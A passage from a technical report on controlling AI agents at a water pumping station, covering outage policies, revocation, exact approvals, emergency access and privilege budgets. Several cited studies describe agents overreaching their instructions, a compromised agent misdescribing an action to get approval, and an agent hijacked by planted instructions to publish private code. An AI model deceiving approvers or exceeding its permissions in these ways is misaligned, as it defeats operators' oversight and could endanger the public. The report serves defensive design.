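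Deochake tested a counter for sites that can't keep a reliable clock. Each heartbeat has a number, and the enforcement point accepts the heartbeat only if its number is higher than the last accepted number by no more than a set limit, such as three. This works as long as new heartbeats keep arriving in order. During complete silence, though, the rule as printed doesn't measure elapsed time, so an agent that had kept three unused heartbeats could apparently still use them hours later, for one call each. Deochake leaves a full analysis of combining clocks and counters to future work.

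### Choosing what each action should do

The plant can choose for each action whether an outage should block it (fail closed), leave it allowed (fail open) or limit it to a reduced version. A single setting for the whole station would be too crude. Allowing everything would let an agent make the most dangerous changes with the least supervision, and refusing everything would stop the observer agent from reading measurements when people at the site might need a summary.

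| Action | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read flow, pressure and pump speed | Fail open | Reading doesn't change the process |
| File a work order | Fail open, but hold it at the station | Staff can review it before anyone acts on it |
| Set the pump's speed | Reduced: 45 to 55 percent, one call in any 30 minutes, until the lease ends | The town may need a change, and the process can tolerate these |
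| Change over to another pump | Fail closed | An interrupted changeover could damage a pump |
| Add an agent or widen a role | Fail closed | The change would outlast the outage |
| Write to the safety system | Always refuse | No agent ever has this permission |
| Safety stop, and operators' controls at the station | Not affected | They don't depend on the agents' permissions |

Here, even under "fail open", the agent needs a valid role and certificate, and it gets no access that it lacked before the outage.

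The OpenID Foundation takes a stricter view in its submission on agent security. It states that systems must fail closed when they can't validate the chain of trust behind a credential, and it warns against silently falling back on stored keys. This is sound advice for office software that connects to strangers' tools over the internet. But if the station applied it to every check that needed the control centre, a radio fault would stop the agent from even reading a pressure gauge. The main objection is to fallbacks that nobody chose or notices. The station's fallback avoids this because its engineers approved it in advance, its signed bundle specifies when it ends, and the tool server logs each use.

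### Does conventional control make refusal safe?

The best argument for failing closed is that the pump doesn't need the agent. The controller's own program kept the town supplied before anyone installed an agent and can do so again for six hours. If so, refusing the agent's calls is clearly the less harmful mistake, because it wastes a little electricity or adds some wear, while accepting calls from a revoked agent could flood a street.

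The argument holds only if the controller's program is still adequate, and it can become inadequate without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers set the program years ago to run the pump at 45 percent, which delivers 90 cubic metres an hour. The town has since grown and now uses 110 an hour on summer days. The operations agent meets that demand by running the pump at 55 percent, so the supply has never faltered and nobody has updated the program.

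The radio now fails when the tank holds 100 cubic metres. The agent's 30-minute lease runs out, and the controller returns to 45 percent. The tank then loses 20 cubic metres an hour. Although every access rule has worked as intended, the tank is empty five hours later, half an hour before the radio comes back.

Staff can also come to depend on an agent in a way that is harder to measure, by losing the manual skills that CISA and its partners warned about. An operator who hasn't set the pump by hand for a year may take longer to notice that the level is falling, and during a radio failure may first have to drive to the site.

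A longer lease would have kept this town supplied, but it would also have hidden the fault in the controller's program until the agent failed for some other reason, such as a computer breakdown or a revocation while the radio was working. It is better to find such a fault in a planned test. CISA and its co-authors recommend testing incident plans at least once a year, and a plant could use one of these tests to suspend the agent's write access for six hours on a busy day, with staff watching the tank. If the level holds, the plant has good evidence that it can fail closed. If it doesn't, engineers should correct the program before they give the agent any more authority.

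### Carrying a withdrawal to the site

People can sometimes get a message through when the link between the machines is down. If the control centre telephones someone at the station, that person can give the decision point the information it lacked, and the two nights in the earlier argument are no longer the same.

The simplest option for that person is a physical switch. Engineers can wire it directly to the pump's controller and program the controller so that, whenever the switch is off, it ignores the register that the agent's tool writes to. The switch works even if an intruder has taken over the agents' computer, because it doesn't depend on the tool server or the gateway. *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure*, an opinion article from the technology company Atos, similarly argues that a kill switch has to work while an outside dependency is down and shouldn't rely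 on the pathway it is meant to control.

The switch should only be able to remove access. If a caller tricks someone into turning the agent off, the pump goes back to its ordinary program, which is tolerable if the plant has tested that program. Turning the agent back on should also require a valid permission from the control centre.

Where nobody is on site, a technician can bring a new policy bundle on a USB stick. For example, the control centre signs bundle 43, which raises the operations agent's minimum epoch from 8 to 9. At the station, the decision point checks the signature, station name and version number before loading the bundle. The agent's permission from epoch 8 then stops working. The version check also prevents someone from loading an outdated bundle from an old stick.

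Travel time matters because a revoked agent can keep acting until the technician arrives. During a 90-minute drive, it could make up to 180 speed changes with its normal permission, but only three under the reduced rules for an outage.

CISA and its co-authors also call removable media a significant route for attacks on isolated systems. They recommend encrypting the data, checking signatures before granting access, restricting who may use such devices, auditing their use and training staff. It would make sense for the station to have one port that accepts only a signed bundle, on a computer that never runs programs from the device.

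### When the link returns

Railway ticket gates show how a system can make decisions locally and reconcile them later. Wang describes Suica, a Japanese ticketing system in everyday public use, whose gates process cards without contacting the central server each time. The gates keep their own records and send them through station servers when communications allow, and the centre then matches them up. Suica involves no AI agents, and its problem is easier because a railway can correct a wrong fare later, whereas a water company can't reverse a flood.

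At the pumping station, the order of events after reconnection matters. If the station restored normal access as soon as it detected the radio, a revoked agent would regain its full range before the revocation arrived. The station should keep the outage rules in force and work through these steps:

1. The station asks for the current epoch of each agent and the current bundle version. These take up very little space, so they can get through even if the radio fails again after a few seconds.
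2. It installs any newer bundle and rejects queued commands and scheduled jobs from older epochs.
3. It confirms the new epoch to the control centre and ends the outage rules for agents that still have permission.
4. It sends its logs, including the work orders it has held, and staff review the work orders before releasing them.

In the first step, the station has to request the current state, not just wait for messages it missed. Liu and colleagues found that when a relay had acknowledged a revocation but not passed it on, the sending software treated the message as delivered. Requesting undelivered messages would therefore not have recovered it.

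Gilbert and Lynch describe a system that could provide a useful standard for this stage. It may return old values while messages are being lost, but must return up-to-date ones once the network has worked without interruption for a set time. In their method, a central computer resends each new value until every other computer acknowledges it. The plant could set the time to two minutes and raise an alarm if a station with a working radio hasn't confirmed the current epoch by then.

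Changes made on both sides during the outage could conflict. For example, someone at the station might narrow the agent's range to between 40 and 55 percent while the control centre narrows it to between 45 and 60. If staff at a cut-off station can only remove access, the station applies both restrictions and allows 45 to 55 percent, whichever change came first. If staff could also widen access locally, someone would have to decide which change should take precedence.

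Each log entry should include the bundle version, the epoch, the station's time and a running number that reveals any missing entries. If the station's clock was wrong, the control centre should record the correction next to the original time, not overwrite it. Any budget used during the outage should count against the agent's next budget.

Some log entries will show calls that the station accepted after the control centre had revoked the permission. On Tuesday night, the speed change at 02:15 was correct according to the information the station had, but the control centre no longer authorized it. The log should show both facts so that investigators know the software followed its rules and the agent acted without authority. In Liu and colleagues' monitoring program, a late confirmation from a gateway updates the record but never erases a violation. For each such entry involving the pump,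 someone should also check the tank, the pipes and the current speed, because the call's effects may persist.

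## How can access be widened for an emergency or an approved action?

A fault at the station may require an action that no agent's role allows. Just-in-time access gives an agent a narrow permission when it needs one and ends it automatically. If the plant widened the agent's role instead, the extra access would probably outlast the fault. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. They add that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges.

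### One write for the maintenance agent

Suppose pump 2 delivers a fifth less water than it should at 55 percent speed, and the control centre has suspended the operations agent's write access until someone finds the cause. The maintenance agent suspects a partly blocked inlet. A blockage should leave the flow nearly normal at a lower speed, whereas a worn impeller (the pump's rotating part) would reduce the flow at both speeds. To find out which it is, the agent needs to change the pump's speed once, which its role forbids.

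| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Set pump 2 to 45 percent |
| Reason | Flow at 55 percent is a fifth below normal; compare it at 45 |
| Approver | Duty operator at the control centre, who may set the pump's speed |
| Scope | Maintenance agent, `set_pump_speed`, pump 2, the value 45, one call |
| Plant state | Pump running at 55 percent, tank between 50 and 80 percent full |
| End | After the call, or ten minutes after approval if the agent hasn't made it |
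| Record | Request, approver, readings at approval and at the call, result |

The permission ends with the call, but the pump stays at 45 percent. When approving the change, the operator should therefore also approve a command for the tool server to return the pump to 55 percent after the test.

Plants already use a similar procedure, called a permit to work, for dangerous maintenance. Healthy Working Lives' *Permit to work* explains that the permit states how long it is valid, and that both parties sign a hand-back when the work is complete. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, also asks in *Permit to Work Systems* whether staff took enough precautions before the work began.

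Approval also has to be quick. CISA and its co-authors warn that delays in just-in-time access can affect safety or push staff towards unofficial systems.

### What an approval must bind

Suppose the operator had instead approved a request to "adjust pump 2 for the flow test". Several later calls would fit that description.

| Call | Vague approval | Exact approval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 percent, straight away | Fits | Allow |
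| 60 percent, during the test | Fits | Refuse: wrong value |
| 45 percent, when the tank is only 20 percent full | Fits | Refuse: plant state has changed |
| 45 percent, the next day | Fits | Refuse: expired |

Software that interprets approvals makes this mistake too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a model that decides whether a coding agent's actions may proceed without the user's approval. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't authorized it to overwrite the project's shared history.

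*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. A compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must commit to exactly the action that runs. The second condition comes from European payment rules, under which an authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee that the payer saw.

One gateway design stores the exact call and writes the approval screen itself, because a compromised agent could leave something out. The approver's phone signs a digital fingerprint of the call, and the gateway then runs only the stored version. In one test, an agent described an email accurately except for an extra recipient. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw the gateway's screen. Across all the attacks, the gateway's screen raised the share the models caught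 from 30 to 98 percent, though the models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks. No people took part, so these figures don't indicate how an operator would do.

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten frameworks and other programs for running agents. The action could change after approval in four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure this. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state let an action run twice on the same approval.

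According to *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), a system that tracks only used tokens can still issue a fresh token for an approval that the agent has already used. If the reply to the maintenance agent's call gets lost and the agent asks again, the tool server must therefore check whether it has already carried out the approved speed change. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) adds a final check that compares the approved values with the outgoing request and stops the action if they differ.

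Electrical substations have for years used commands tied to a specific target, value and time limit. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*, documentation for an industrial control program, describes a "select before operate" command for equipment such as switches. A client reserves the switch and states the intended value, then must send the command before a time limit expires. Both messages must carry the same originator and sequence number. To use this for approved actions, a plant would still have to add a person's approval.

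An exact approval can still miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send an approved recipient a file built from data the user had said not to share. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about office tasks, using one of four approval screens.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
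|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information seems to help, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. For the flow test, the screen should show the expected tank level at the end of the test and any recent speed changes, as well as the number 45.

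### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reported in March that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93 percent of permission requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was making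 the case for its own product.

Some users stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with coding agents. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. People who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed every action separately. The group that set rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran did so because someone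 approved them. A plant's review board could make the same mistake by leaving difficult cases to whichever operator is on duty.

There seems to be no comparable experiment with control-room operators. They are trained, know the process and answer for the result, so they would probably catch more than paid testers did. But long runs of harmless requests could dull their attention too. If every call by the operations agent needed approval, an operator could face 50 requests in 25 minutes. It would be better to enforce the ordinary limits automatically and save approvals for exceptions such as the flow test.

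Operators may also pay more attention when approving a whole plan than when approving its steps one by one. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests, although they may have rejected many plans because the work was poor, not because it was dangerous. A plant could measure its operators' attention by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the tool server will never carry out.

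Replacing the operator with a model is harder to justify. On real coding work, Anthropic's March version blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions but missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous ones. Anthropic cautions that it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A model tuned for coding is also not specifically trained to judge whether a pump can safely run at 45 percent.

### Emergency access

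Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is a prepared way around the normal rules for situations that leave no time for a request. CISA and its co-authors call it "non-negotiable" for operational technology, because overly strict access controls mustn't endanger safety, performance or reliability. They advise plants to write the procedures beforehand and, where necessary, to create short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts.

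At the pumping station, emergency access could use a hardware key in a sealed cabinet. Opening the cabinet sets off an alarm, and the key unlocks the operators' local screen for one hour. The key has to work without the radio, the agents' computer or the decision point, since any of these may be part of the emergency. The local log goes to the control centre as soon as the link allows, and someone reviews every use.

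Without that review, people may start using the emergency route for convenience. In Norway, health workers used emergency self-authorization to open about half of 100,000 patient records, according to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, reports that nurses often override the normal checks when nothing is urgent, and that the likely causes include queues and unclear procedures. If operators at the station keep opening the cabinet, the plant should find out whether ordinary approval is too slow.

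The best argument for giving an agent emergency access is speed, because an agent at the station could act within seconds while the nearest technician was an hour away. But emergency access relies on its holder to recognise a real emergency, and a false message or a stuck gauge could lead an agent to conclude wrongly that there is one. Auditing is also a weaker safeguard for an agent because, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out, an agent lacks the fear of having to explain a bad decision that may hold a person back.

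Only people should hold emergency access. An agent can still raise the alarm, collect readings and prepare a command for someone to check. If engineers know in advance that an emergency needs a response within seconds, they can program that response into the controller and test it. People should use the emergency account on a machine without an AI assistant, because an assistant might inherit the account's access.

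### When nobody answers

An approver may be asleep, busy with another fault or cut off by a broken radio link. Silence should never count as approval. If the approver doesn't respond within a few minutes, the maintenance agent's request should go to a named deputy, then expire if the deputy doesn't respond either. Without approval, the agent can still file a work order and keep reading the flow while the pump runs under its existing controls. If the link returns after the request has expired, the tool server must not carry out the request.

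ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend that agents by default stop and refer uncertain cases to people. Claude Code goes further when it runs without a user present, ending its own process after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. This is reasonable for a coding task, but plant operators would need to know that the pump keeps running safely when the agent stops.

If someone is at the station, the operator can also approve the test by telephone. The code read out would have to be calculated from the exact command and its expiry time, so that a code for 45 percent fails if the agent requests 60. An ordinary one-time code isn't enough because, as Kodathala and colleagues note, it can be used for a different action.

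### Putting a price on extra access

Approvals treat each request separately. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, published in October 2026, proposes charging an agent for the extra access it holds, to give the agent a reason to request less access and return it sooner.

Each agent has a free baseline of permissions and an outer limit, or envelope, set by its owner. Between the two, it can obtain temporary leases by spending from a budget that refills over time. Some combinations are forbidden at any price, such as access to untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel in the same session. The cost per minute is:

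cost = s × Σ (h × w)

Here w is the power of each extra permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests and falls over time. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of three elements. It is 1.5 when one element is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses the third. The agent sees these budget deductions before it chooses a tool, but a separate issuer enforces them. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra access.

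In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes a program by obtaining read access for six minutes, then adding write access for another six. This uses 93 units, while holding both permissions for 20 minutes would have used 240. In a second example, an agent receives planted instructions to collect and publish private code. It gains access to eight private projects before it has too few units left for a ninth. The rule on forbidden combinations stops it from publishing the code, even after its read access has ended.

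These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative settings. The simulation did not include a language model, so it is unknown whether agents would respond to the prices. The closest evidence is from a separate experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, in which privilege labels often delayed models' use of powerful tools without preventing it.

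The prices also suit a pump poorly because they depend on how long an agent holds access, not on what it does with that access. If the operations agent set the pump to 60 percent and gave up access within a minute, it would be charged for only that minute, however long the pump stayed at that speed. The example's budget would also do little to limit access during a long outage. If the speed permission were the agent's only extra access, renewing it for six hours would cost about 2,200 units, and the budget could supply almost 2,400.

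The paper acknowledges that the budget limits exposure but not harm. For access whose misuse can't be undone, it recommends either forbidding the access or requiring approval for each use. It also warns that a hijacked agent could use up the whole budget and block legitimate work. Emergency access for people should therefore never draw on an agent's budget.
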